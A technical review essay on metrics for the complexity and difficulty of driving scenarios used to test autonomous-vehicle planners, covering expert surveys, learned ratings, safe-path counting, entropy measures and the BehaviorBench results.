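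*Improvement and validation of a highway traffic complexity metric for test scenarios*, a master's thesis by Yu (2020), describes the Munich researchers' survey of experts. Twenty-five people, most of whom worked in the car industry, rated the importance of each attribute from 1 to 5. Twenty of them also rated the complexity of 20 motorway clips on the same scale.

The survey gave little basis for weighting the attributes differently. Only two of the 78 possible pairs of the 13 attributes differed significantly in importance. The experts considered both unpredictable movement and variation in speed and acceleration more important than the types of vehicle present. With so few experts and so many comparisons, the survey could easily have missed other real differences.

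The experts' ratings of the clips also conflicted with their answers about which attributes were important. When Ponn and colleagues gave high weights to the attributes the experts had called important, the score matched the ratings less well. People can judge a scene without being able to say accurately what they based their judgement on. The final weights are a compromise between the two sets of answers.

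The published list has 14 weights for 13 attributes, and they add up to 1.087. Removing one of its eight weights of 0.087 leaves 13 that add up to exactly 1, so the extra number is probably a misprint. Eleven of the remaining weights are between 0.077 and 0.1 and the other two are close to zero, so the weighted sum is nearly a plain average of eleven attributes.

Even with equal weights, attributes don't influence the total equally. Yu tested this by giving all 13 the same weight and measuring how much each affected the total. In one recording, the number of actions by surrounding vehicles had the most influence, while the time gap between vehicles had practically none because its scaled value was almost always zero. The choice of scale for each attribute therefore also affects its influence, though less visibly than its weight does.

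With equal weights, the score agreed only moderately with the experts' ratings of the 20 clips, with a rank correlation of about 0.60 based on the thesis's figures. One clip had the sixth-highest score, 0.62, but 15 of the 20 experts gave it the lowest possible rating and the other five gave it the next lowest. Yu compared the score with the experts' median ratings in broad bands and counted three of the 20 clips as disagreements.

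Yu describes the ratings as reliable, citing a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 for the attributes and 0.86 for the clips, out of a maximum of 1. But alpha, as the thesis calculates it, is high when some experts consistently give high ratings and others consistently give low ones, so it doesn't measure whether the experts agree. Five of the 20 clips received every rating from 1 to 5.

### Training a model on people's ratings

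If people can rate a scene's complexity but can't explain how they weigh its features, a model can learn directly from their ratings. Liu and Hansen (2019), in *Towards Complexity Level Classification of Driving Scenarios Using Environmental Information*, used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. According to de Gelder and colleagues, Liu and Hansen trained it on scenarios labelled with perceived complexity. Its inputs were map data from OpenStreetMap, surrounding vehicles detected in video, and background information such as weather, time and location.

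A random forest can learn that one feature matters only in combination with another. For example, parked cars might add complexity near a pedestrian crossing but hardly any on a motorway slip road. A weighted sum has to give parked cars the same weight in both places. However, a regulator can check 13 weights much more easily than hundreds of decision trees.

Zhang, Eskandarian and Du (2021) give a larger example in *Attention-based Neural Network for Driving Environment Complexity Perception*. They randomly selected 800 videos from Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of American driving footage, and kept the 786 that were usable. They cut each video into ten four-second clips, 7,860 in all. Volunteers watched all the videos at least three times, first to get a general impression, then to label each clip from 0 (easiest) to 4 (hardest), and finally to check their labels.

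The researchers' network uses software to detect objects in 12 frames from the clip. It turns these detections into heat maps that give people higher values than vehicles of the same size. It then combines the heat maps with the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning to predict the volunteers' label.

| Label | Clips | Share of all clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,581 | 32.8% | 91.6% |
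| 1 | 3,523 | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 1,461 | 18.6% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 254 | 3.2% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 41 | 0.5% | 75.0% |

Overall accuracy was 91.22%, compared with about 45% for always guessing the most common label. But the network was least accurate on the most complex clips, which matter most to testers. Its 75% accuracy on label 4 was six correct answers out of eight. Random selection had produced only 41 such clips. The same shortage of rare events led Waymo to search millions of miles of driving.

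The overall figure may also be too high. The validation set has 1,572 clips, which isn't a multiple of ten, so the researchers can't have kept all ten clips from every video together. If they divided the clips at random, the network trained on footage from just before or after most of the clips it was tested on. A fairer test would use whole videos, or cities, that were not in the training data.

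Some of the errors came from poor visibility. At night, the object detector missed most vehicles, especially in rain, and the heat maps were nearly blank. Two such clips gave the network almost identical input, although volunteers had labelled one 0 and the other 3. Darkness made the scene harder for people but also removed the information needed to predict that difficulty.

Because the network also uses the car's speed and acceleration, its score partly reflects how somebody drove. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the braking can help the network predict a high label. A tester has speed and acceleration data for a recording, but not for a scenario that no vehicle has driven yet.

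### Would other people give the same ratings?

Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely the volunteers agreed with each other. A network can reproduce one group's labels accurately even if another group would have labelled the clips differently.

Deo, Meoli and colleagues, in *On Control Transitions in Autonomous Driving*, directly measured how much raters agreed. They showed six experienced drivers two-second clips from a partly automated Tesla and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how hard it would be to take over control at the end of each clip. All six rated the same 90 clips.

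The researchers measured agreement between raters on a scale from 0 to 1. A single rater's original ratings scored only 0.23, largely because some people were stricter than others. Converting each person's ratings to a common scale raised this to 0.52, so about half of the variation in one person's converted ratings reflected the clip, and the rest came mainly from disagreement or inconsistency. The average of all six raters was much more reliable, at 0.87.

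The standard formula for averaging ratings shows how many people a benchmark would need. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.52, averaging four raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging nine gives 0.91. A benchmark with 8,000 clips would need 32,000 ratings to reach 0.81 and 72,000 to reach 0.91. Deo and colleagues divided 3,038 further clips among the raters, so the scores for most of their clips are only as reliable as one person's rating.

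The ratings did follow a sensible pattern. Raters considered junctions and motorway entrances harder than car parks, and lane changes and left turns harder than right turns. Ratings also rose with the number of vehicles and pedestrians. Speed made no apparent difference, which surprised the researchers, who suggest that people may underestimate speed on video or that fast traffic tends to be less dense. Either explanation is a reason to be careful with ratings from people who only watch, since drivers in Kondyli and colleagues' experiment slowed down to cope with a complex street.

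People who do the driving may not distinguish fine levels of complexity either. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), 29 people drove in a simulator at three designed levels of complexity and rated how complicated it was to drive safely. They rated the second and third levels as more complicated than the first, but their ratings of the second and third did not differ significantly. Distracting the drivers also raised their ratings, and had a larger effect than the surroundings did, which a score that describes only the scene can't account for.

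### Scoring pairs of vehicles

Learned scores need a great many ratings. The alternative in *Dynamic driving environment complexity quantification method and its verification* (2021) is to calculate complexity from the way vehicles move relative to one another, then use drivers' ratings only to check the result. De Gelder and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Select the vehicles close enough to affect the ego vehicle. The size of this area changes with the situation and follows from a theory of safe distances.
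2. Score each of these vehicles as a pair with the ego vehicle, using the angle at which they meet, their relative speed and the distance between them.
3. Combine the pairs into one number and smooth it over time, because a person's impression of a scene doesn't jump from one frame to the next.

Scoring each pair of vehicles by angle and relative speed corrects one weakness of counting. Five cars travelling alongside the ego vehicle at the same speed add five to a count, while one car crossing its path adds only one. The pairwise score can give the crossing car more weight than the other five combined.

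The researchers applied the method to recordings from urban roads in Shanghai. They tested its consistency with drivers' judgements using a measure of agreement between raters, in effect treating the formula as one more rater. De Gelder and colleagues accept that the method is consistent with drivers' ratings. This is better support than the Munich score has, because the Munich researchers used the ratings of the 20 clips to set their weights. However, the method covers only interactions between vehicles, so in the left turn with a van and a pedestrian, it would score only the van.

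In *Complexity Evaluation for Urban Intersection Scenarios in Autonomous Driving Tests*, Li, Zong and colleagues argue that researchers often derive complexity indirectly from the driving risk of autonomous vehicles, which makes their evaluations subjective and incomplete. The vehicle-pair method avoids this by starting from recorded traffic movements.

### Has a planner trained on enough complex scenes?

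Complexity can also help to judge whether a planner's training prepared it for a particular scene. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, assumed that a planner needs more examples of complex scenes than of simple ones. They defined its competence in a scene as

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

where coverage is the number of similar scenes in the training data, divided by the number considered sufficient, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose 2,000 examples are sufficient and a scene has a complexity of 0.4. If the training data contains 500 similar scenes, coverage is 0.25 and competence is 0.15. With 2,000 or more, competence rises to 0.6.

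The complexity score is a plain average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the variety of elements in the scene, the number of obstacles such as cones and barriers, and the demands of other road users. Before scaling, the third part is

ego speed × the sum, over all road users, of (0.5e^−|x| + 0.5e^−|z|) × a factor for the type of road user

where *x* is the distance ahead or behind and *z* is the distance to the side.

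This formula has some odd consequences. When the ego vehicle is stationary, the third part drops to its minimum however many people are nearby, so busy traffic does not raise it for a car waiting to turn left. If the distances are in metres, a pedestrian directly ahead counts almost the same at 100 metres as at 10. But a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, perhaps about to step off the kerb, counts only about 1/150 as much as one 10 metres directly ahead.

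To test the competence score, Braat and colleagues trained a planner on nuPlan's Singapore data and compared its predicted paths with recorded driving in Boston. Higher competence was associated with smaller errors, and the correlations (−0.09 to −0.10) were statistically significant, but competence explained only about 1% of the variation in error. The share of predictions that ended more than two metres from the recorded position even rose between the lowest and middle levels of competence.

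Braat and colleagues point out that a planner can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In one example with low competence, the planner correctly stayed behind a stationary vehicle. They also say that their description of scenes leaves out relevant context, including how a situation develops over time. They acknowledge a flaw in the formula, which gives a scene with the maximum complexity of 1 a competence of 0, no matter how many similar scenes the planner has trained on.

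It is also unclear whether complexity improved the prediction, because Braat and colleagues tested only the combined score. The highest complexity score in the data was about 0.55, so complexity could reduce competence by roughly half at most, while low coverage could reduce it to zero. Comparing the combined score with coverage alone would show whether complexity adds any information about where the planner will fail.

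## Measuring difficulty by counting safe paths and by unpredictability

A driving situation is hard if few of the available manoeuvres end well. Testers can measure difficulty by working out everything the ego vehicle could do and how much of it avoids a crash, without weighting scene features or asking people for ratings. Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues at New York University and NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving vehicles, did this in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021).

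Programs that search for dangerous scenarios usually look for collisions or near-collisions, but some of these are unavoidable. If a car swerves into the ego vehicle from half a metre away, every planner fails, so the test can't distinguish a good planner from a bad one. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore call a scenario interesting only if at least one path avoids the crash. Time to collision doesn't show whether such a path exists.

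### How the search works

1. Start a few time steps before the end of the scenario, with the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed. Each step lasts half a second.
2. Work out every position the vehicle could reach in one step, given its limits on steering, acceleration and braking. These positions form a curved band, which the method divides into a grid with 0.5-metre spacing.
3. Remove positions that are off the road or that overlap another vehicle at that moment.
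4. Repeat from each remaining position until the scenario ends. Each surviving chain of positions is a safe path.
5. If no path survives, start one step earlier and search again.

Storing every path separately soon takes too much memory, since ten surviving options at each step produce a million paths after six steps. Ghodsi and colleagues instead use a grid with one cell for each combination of position, heading and speed, and store in each cell the number of safe paths that lead there. If three paths from one cell and four from another arrive at the same new cell, the new cell stores seven. Adding up the counts in all the cells at the last step gives the total number of safe paths.

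### Six measures of how hard it is to escape

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inverse number of safe paths | 1 ÷ the number of safe paths |
| Unsafe percentage | Share of on-road paths that hit another vehicle |
| Average effort | Total steering and acceleration along a safe path, averaged over all safe paths |
| Minimum effort | The same total for the easiest safe path |
| Narrowness | 1 ÷ the average, over all safe paths, of the fewest options the vehicle has at any step |
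| Critical time | The latest moment to start avoiding the collision, in seconds before it happens |

Higher values are meant to indicate harder scenarios. For example, a critical time of two seconds requires a planner to act earlier than one of half a second. This metric applies only to scenarios that include a collision.

Suppose a vehicle has four possible first moves and three possible second moves after each, which makes 12 paths that stay on the road. Nine end in a collision and three are safe. The unsafe percentage is 9 ÷ 12 = 75%, and the inverse number of safe paths is 1/3.

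Two scenarios can share these figures but differ in narrowness. In the first, two of the four first moves hit a vehicle immediately. One of the remaining moves has two safe continuations and the other has one. The smallest number of safe options at any step is therefore 2 on two of the safe paths and 1 on the third. These average 5/3, so narrowness is 0.6. In the second scenario, three of the first moves hit a vehicle immediately, and all three continuations of the fourth are safe. Every safe path therefore starts with the only safe first move, so narrowness is 1, the maximum.

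Narrowness, as defined, can be too low when a move is safe at first but leads to a collision later. If the three bad first moves in the second scenario caused a collision half a second later instead of immediately, they would count as options, because the vehicle could reach those positions safely. The smallest number of options on each safe path would rise to three and narrowness would fall to 1/3, although the planner would still have only one correct first move.

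The inverse number of safe paths barely distinguishes between scenarios that have many safe paths. A scenario with 100 safe paths scores 0.01 and one with 10,000 scores 0.0001, on a scale that runs to 1. A finer grid also creates more paths, so researchers can't compare counts from different grids.

### Tests on recorded and generated traffic

Ghodsi and colleagues took three-second scenarios from NGSIM, a set of recordings that includes rush-hour traffic on a 500-metre stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco. They chose a random vehicle as the ego vehicle in each scenario.

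They also generated dangerous scenarios in NVIDIA's simulator. Starting from 70 random freeway situations, they made nine variations of each, in which one or two "attacking" vehicles moved towards the ego vehicle. Of these 630 runs, 208 ended in a collision. The search suggested that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the collisions by acting about two seconds beforehand.

Each scenario's difficulty score is the sum of every metric except critical time, with each metric scaled from 0 to 1 across the set. The hardest generated scenario scored 3.95 and the hardest recorded one 3.22. However, the recorded rush-hour traffic had a slightly higher average, even though the generated scenarios contained vehicles trying to cause a crash. This is probably because dense traffic requires a lot of braking, which raises both effort metrics, two of the five metrics in the score.

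Average effort is especially misleading. It was high in the hardest generated scenarios, where the few safe paths all required sharp manoeuvres, but also in the easiest, where many paths were safe and some were needlessly elaborate. Adding average effort to the score therefore makes some easy scenarios look harder, while adding minimum effort does not.

Scaling each metric across the set also means that adding one scenario can reverse the order of two others. Suppose effort in a set ranges from 2 to 6 and narrowness from 0.2 to 1, and someone then adds a scenario with an effort of 22.

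| Scenario | Effort | Narrowness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 6 | 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Tight gap | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Neither scenario has changed, but the tight gap is now the harder one. A benchmark would need scales fixed in advance to avoid this.

The abstract reports a "strong correlation" between the metrics and human intuition, but the evidence in the preprint is the researchers' own assessment of three generated scenarios. In the easiest, which scored 1.68, the ego vehicle could escape an attacker on its left by moving into an open lane on its right. In the next, which scored 2.58, there were attackers in front and behind, but the ego vehicle could escape to the left. In the hardest, which scored 3.61, the edge of the road also restricted the escape. This order is sensible, but the researchers used no independent raters and reported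 no correlation coefficient. Three scenarios ranked at random would also match the expected order one time in six.

### When other road users react

Like a simulation that replays recorded traffic, the search assumes that every other road user follows the same path whatever the ego vehicle does. This assumption makes the search fast, because the program can calculate in advance which positions will be occupied, but it also causes errors in both directions.

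Counting safe paths against recorded traffic can misclassify braking as unsafe because the recorded car behind never slowed, although its driver would probably have braked in response. A path can also be wrongly classed as safe because the recorded pedestrian stayed at the kerb, when that pedestrian might have stepped out if the ego vehicle had slowed.

The assumption that other vehicles do not react is more reasonable for a three-second emergency on a freeway than for a town street where people negotiate. Ghodsi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and built a version that would let other vehicles react by storing every chain separately. They found that it was too slow and needed too much memory to be used widely.

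In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, NVIDIA researchers Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) later measured the reactions themselves. They replaced one vehicle's recent movements with different ones, such as a lane change, and used a prediction model to estimate how everyone else's future paths would shift. The shift would always be zero if those paths were fixed, and a large shift means that the road users strongly affect one another.

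The comparison with human judgement is also much better. Five people each chose the more interactive scenario in 1,000 pairs. The researchers trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the scenarios in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The best version of their measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with this ranking, while simple rules, such as counting vehicles within five metres, stayed below 0.3. However, the people judged how interactive a scenario was, not how hard it was to drive. Two planners had shorter average times to collision in scenarios with higher scores, which is some evidence that the measure also reflects difficulty.

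### Entropy as a measure of unpredictability

A prediction model can also show how uncertain other road users' behaviour is. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible action, and the sum covers all of them. If a pedestrian is equally likely to cross or wait, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probability of crossing is 0.95, it is

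−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The first pedestrian is therefore more than three times as unpredictable as the second by this measure. But a pedestrian with a 0.05 probability of crossing also scores 0.29 bits, although a planner should treat someone who will almost certainly cross very differently from someone who will almost certainly wait. Entropy also measures uncertainty regardless of whether it poses any danger, so a shopper who is equally likely to enter either of two shops scores 1 bit without affecting traffic.

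Adding up the entropy of each road user can also exaggerate the total. Two pedestrians who decide independently have a combined entropy of 2 bits if each is equally likely to cross or wait. A parent and child holding hands have only 1 bit between them, because they cross or wait together.

The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the possible outcomes are. Two equally likely paths give 1 bit whether they are 10 centimetres or 4 metres apart. *Trajectory Entropy* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a different calculation under a similar name. The main part of the calculation multiplies the squared distance between each pair of predicted paths, at each moment, by the model's confidence in each path. With a confidence of 0.5 in each, paths 10 centimetres apart contribute 0.0025 and paths 4 metres apart contribute 4. The paper uses the total to decide which road users need further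 rounds of prediction, and reports that this improved planning by up to 16.48%.

### An entropy score for six scenarios

*Complexity Evaluation of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (Issler, Goss and Akbaş, 2024) uses entropy to score whole scenarios. It builds on a 2021 method by Zhang, Ma and colleagues that treats all of a vehicle's feasible paths as equally likely. The entropy of *n* equally likely paths is log₂ *n*, so 8 paths give 3 bits and 64 give 6. More room to manoeuvre therefore raises the complexity score, whereas in the safe-path method it usually makes a scenario count as easier.

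Issler and colleagues instead give the ego vehicle 15 possible paths, with a higher probability *p* for those near the centre. Each path adds −*p* log₂ *p* to the score, and so does every other road user in the way of that path, weighted by 1 for vehicles, 0.9 for bicycles and 0.8 for pedestrians. They compared the scores with 10,000 simulated runs of each scenario type and counted braking harder than 4.5 m/s² as a near-collision.

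| Scenario | Score | Collisions | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, with a car close ahead | 7.75 | 35.48%* | 23.23%* |
| Two lanes with traffic | 7.57 | 6.69% | 21.84% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4.72 | 0% | 19.95% |
| Three lanes with traffic | 4.40 | 0% | 0% |
| Cut-in, with the car ahead farther away | 4.01 | 35.48%* | 23.23%* |
| Empty road | 3.87 | 0% | 0% |

*The simulation combined the two cut-ins.

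Issler and colleagues conclude that the scores and the simulation produced the same ranking, but that is true only if the combined cut-in takes the higher of its two scores. The other cut-in scored barely more than an empty road.

The score is low because the researchers gave the cut-in manoeuvre a probability of only 0.0044, and under the entropy formula an unlikely event adds little, however surprising it would be. In the first scenario, the car cutting in adds 0.17 to the score, while the car driving straight ahead adds 3.70. The manoeuvre that caused the danger therefore makes up about 2% of the total.

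The probabilities of the 15 paths also add up to 1.96 instead of 1, so the scores aren't true entropies in bits. The method takes the other road users' movements as known, so it doesn't measure how unpredictable they are in a particular scene. The collision rate for cut-ins is unreliable because the simulated ego vehicle stopped recognising the merging car partway through the manoeuvre.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

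The score depends on the model used to estimate the probabilities of road users' actions. A model that uses only positions might give a pedestrian at the kerb a 0.5 probability of crossing. A model that also accounts for the pedestrian being absorbed in a phone might give 0.05. For the same scene, the entropy is 1 bit with the first model and 0.29 bits with the second.

A high score may also mean only that the situation is unlike the model's training data. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) separates this effect from real unpredictability by comparing several prediction models. Suppose two models both give a pedestrian a 0.5 probability of crossing. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so all of the entropy is attributed to the pedestrian's unpredictability. If one model instead gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit,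 but each model's own prediction has only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between the models. A complexity score should use only the part that reflects the scene, here 0.29 bits, although models trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same way.

The choice of model also affects related measures. When Ding and colleagues tried four prediction models, average agreement with the ranking based on human choices ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

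In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Jaiswal (2026) measured how wrong a prediction turned out to be, rather than how uncertain it was beforehand. A small neural network received the first half of each of 1,322 five-second nuPlan scenarios and predicted a compressed description of the second half. Jaiswal took a larger error to mean a more complex scenario, ranked 58 scenario types by their average error, and then repeated the ranking with a simpler predictor that assumes everyone keeps their current velocity. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31.

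The network ranked left turns near the top, as one would hope, but it placed "near multiple pedestrians" among the three lowest scenario types. It was only modestly good at finding the scenarios that nuPlan's own labels define as complex, with an average precision of 0.512. Random ordering would score 0.436 and an untrained copy of the network scored 0.489, so most of the small gain over chance didn't come from learning how traffic behaves.

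### Entropy in simulation, training and failure detection

Entropy can also help compare datasets. *OpenTraj* (2020) applied it to recordings of people's movements and found higher overall entropy where people had no main direction of travel. But the predictability of individual paths covered a similar range in most datasets. The exception was a set of recordings of dense crowds at a bottleneck. A ranking of datasets could therefore depend on whether it used overall entropy or the predictability of individual paths.

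More recent work calculates entropy as a scene unfolds. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) measures it in a traffic simulator that picks each road user's next movement from a fixed list. The entropy is low when a few movements are much more likely than the rest. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a driving system that assigns probabilities to several interpretations of a scene and updates them as new observations arrive. In its examples, entropy starts near the maximum and then falls. In most of them, one interpretation becomes nearly certain, but in a night-time accident the leading one levels off at a probability of about 0.6. If every scene starts near the maximum, peak entropy can't distinguish easy scenes from hard ones, so the entropy remaining after a few seconds would be more useful.

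Other researchers measure the planner's uncertainty about its own path, or entropy, which is a poor guide to choosing training data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) added 4,000 clips to a planner's training set. Randomly chosen clips raised its driving score from 72.0 to 80.38, while the clips with the highest entropy raised it to only 73.46 and clips chosen for variety raised it to 83.63. In a second dataset that already concentrated on difficult driving, the results for random and high-entropy clips differed by less than one point. These results show that the high-entropy clips were less useful for training, but not that they were easy.

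The planner's entropy predicts failures somewhat better. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths. Many of these are nearly identical, so the planner can seem uncertain when it is only choosing between slightly different ways of driving straight on. *Centaur* therefore takes a sample of the paths, groups them into five directions and calculates the entropy of the groups. It flags a likely failure when this entropy exceeds half its maximum.

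The flags caught 62.8% of the failures, which made up 15.6% of the test. Overall accuracy was 73.6%, lower than the 84.4% that a system would get by never flagging anything. But accuracy is a poor measure when failures are uncommon. The figures imply that about a third of the flags were correct, roughly twice the rate for flags placed at random. (The failure rate itself needs checking. *Centaur* defines a failure as a score of 0 and gives the planner an average of 90.3 out of 100 on the same test, but with 15.6% of scores at 0 the average couldn't exceed 84.4.)

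## BehaviorBench and whether a complexity score ranks difficulty

A complexity score can rank benchmarks by difficulty only if planners do worse in the scenarios it rates as complex. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026), written mostly by researchers at the University of Freiburg and Bosch, comes closest to testing this directly. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes one set of the 1,000 recorded scenarios with the highest "interactivity score" and another of 1,000 random ones. The paper runs the same planners on both sets.

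### Why a high nuPlan score means little

The researchers wanted harder scenarios because planners were already scoring close to the maximum on the usual test, Val14. *Mosaic* (2026) describes Val14 as a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types, each scored from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, sets the scenario's score to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures.

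PDM-Closed (PDM), the rule-based planner that won nuPlan's 2023 competition, averages about 92 on Val14. It works in three steps:

1. Assume that all other road users will keep their current velocity for the next four seconds.
2. Generate 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds.
3. Score each one for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drive the best.

To generate these options, PDM uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead:

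acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* the desired gap. The car accelerates on an open road and accelerates less as it nears its desired speed or the car ahead. PDM cannot change lanes and does not model how other drivers might respond to it, yet it outperforms several learned planners on Val14.

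Some of PDM's lead may come from choosing paths with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's score. But a planner can do well without copying that score. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports 90.0 for a textbook planner that follows the route and uses its own scoring function.

Val14 leaves so little room for improvement that it can hide large differences between planners. BehaviorBench presents a hybrid that drives like PDM until all 15 options score zero, then hands control to a learned planner. This raised the score from 92.1 to 92.5 on Val14 and from 24.1 to 57.1 on the interactive set, although the version tested on the interactive set had a more elaborate fallback.

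High Val14 scores also don't carry over to other places. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), PDM's score fell from 92.8 on Val14 to 48.1 on scenarios from five cities. Its scores in individual cities ranged from 27 to 78. PDM had the best collision record of the planners tested but often made too little progress.

### The interactivity score

BehaviorBench uses nine-second scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The score for each is

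*S* = λ × Σ *w*ᵢ × min(*c*ᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

where *c*ᵢ is the measured amount of each component, τᵢ is the amount at which that component reaches its maximum, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The multiplier λ is 1 if the ego vehicle must turn or change lanes to reach its destination, and 0.5 otherwise.

The table applies the formula to two invented scenarios.

| Component | Weight | Maximum at | Left turn | Straight on |
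|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 | 2 → 0.15 | 4 → 0.30 |
| Changes in acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 | 30 → 0.075 | 60 → 0.15 |
| Changes in steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Tenths of a second with time to collision under 3 s | 0.20 | 60 | 12 → 0.04 | 30 → 0.10 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 | 8 → 0.08 | 12 → 0.10 |
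| Distance to the destination | 0.10 | 100 m | 60 m → 0.06 | 60 m → 0.06 |
| Sum | | | 0.555 | 0.74 |
| Sum × λ | | | **0.555** | **0.37** |

The car going straight has twice as many crossing paths and spends longer close to a collision, but its final score is lower. A scenario without a turn or lane change cannot score above 0.5, however many people cross in front of the car.

The count of crossing paths also ignores timing, so a van that passes the same spot seven seconds after the ego vehicle counts as much as one that arrives at the same time. Three components depend on how the recorded driver drove, and time to collision measures criticality, so the score isn't a pure measure of complexity. It has no component for gaze or gestures.

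### How BehaviorBench scores a drive

For each scenario, BehaviorBench calculates

no at-fault collision × stayed on the road × reached the destination × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

The first three factors are either 0 or 1. Lane alignment is the share of time the vehicle points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and lane centring falls as the vehicle drifts from the middle of the lane.

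If a planner reaches its destination safely with 0.3 for comfort, 0.7 for alignment and 0.6 for centring, it scores 0.06 + 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.59. If it waits safely at a junction until time runs out, it scores 0, the same as if it had caused a crash.

### PDM and PPO change places

The table shows five planners' average scores, multiplied by 100, when IDM controls the surrounding vehicles. PPO, named after its training algorithm, learned by driving among copies of itself, with rewards for reaching destinations and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. SMART learned to imitate recorded drivers.

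| Planner | Random set | Interactive set |
|---|---|---|
| PDM and PPO hybrid | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| PDM | 63.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| IDM | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| SMART | 48.1 | 28.1 |

All five planners did worse on the interactive set, as a valid difficulty score should predict. The choice of scenarios also changed the ranking. PDM led PPO by about 6 points on the random set but trailed it by 21 on the interactive set, where it also fell behind SMART.

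The reversal also depends on the scoring rule. In the paper's detailed results, PPO reached its destination in 92.2% of the random scenarios and PDM in only 67.7%. PDM still scored higher overall because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane, which gave it about 0.94 points per successful drive compared with PPO's 0.65. If the benchmark counted only safe arrivals, PPO would lead on both sets.

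### Polite traffic can be harder

The researchers repeated the test with other kinds of traffic. They trained one network to drive in different styles by varying its rewards. In its cautious style, the network avoids exceeding 10 m/s (36 km/h) or letting its time to collision with the car ahead fall below eight seconds. In its aggressive style, the limits are 45 m/s (162 km/h) and one second.

| Surrounding traffic | PDM, random | PPO, random | PDM, interactive | PPO, interactive |
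|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 24.1 | 45.1 |
| Copies of PPO | 67.1 | 64.6 | 29.2 | 59.5 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 47.2 |
| Replayed recording | 56.9 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 46.5 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 42.6 |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 | 8.4 | 40.1 |
| Mix of the three styles | 51.6 | 55.4 | 12.7 | 42.6 |

PPO leads on the interactive set in every kind of traffic. On the random set, PDM leads in the first four kinds and PPO in the last four, so the order reverses between the two sets in only half the kinds of traffic. One of the kinds where it reverses is SMART, the most realistic simulated traffic by a standard measure.

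PDM did worst in cautious traffic, reaching its destination in only 8.7% of the interactive scenarios. The cautious vehicles stop to give way and block PDM, which can't go round them, so they all wait. PPO's weakness is that it relies on other vehicles behaving like its training partners. On the interactive set, it caused a collision in 0.5% of scenarios among copies of itself but in 21.2% when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

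The interactivity score can't predict these differences because it comes from the original recording and stays the same whatever controls the traffic. PDM's average on the interactive set ranges from 8.4 to 30.4 depending on the traffic. A complexity score calculated in advance therefore needs to be tested with several kinds of traffic.

### Is the interactive set really harder?

Much of PDM's fall reflects its own inability to change lanes, because the multiplier λ favours scenarios that need a lane change or a turn. In IDM traffic, PDM mostly got stuck. The share of destinations it reached fell from 67.7% on the random set to 24.8% on the interactive one, while its rate of at-fault collisions rose only from 1.2% to 1.7%.

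Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) show in *RAD-LAD* how much such a limitation can matter. They let a PDM-style planner change lanes, replan its route at every step and relax some rules when blocked. On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed interactive scenarios, the improved planner scored 72, against PDM's 42. Adding a language model that reasons about the traffic raised the score only to 74.

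Ghosh and colleagues distinguish geometric difficulty, such as finding a way round a parked van, from semantic difficulty, such as working out who will go first. Their results suggest that interPlan's difficulty is largely geometric, although its designers meant it to test interaction. A high score on an "interactive" benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a planner can handle interactions with people.

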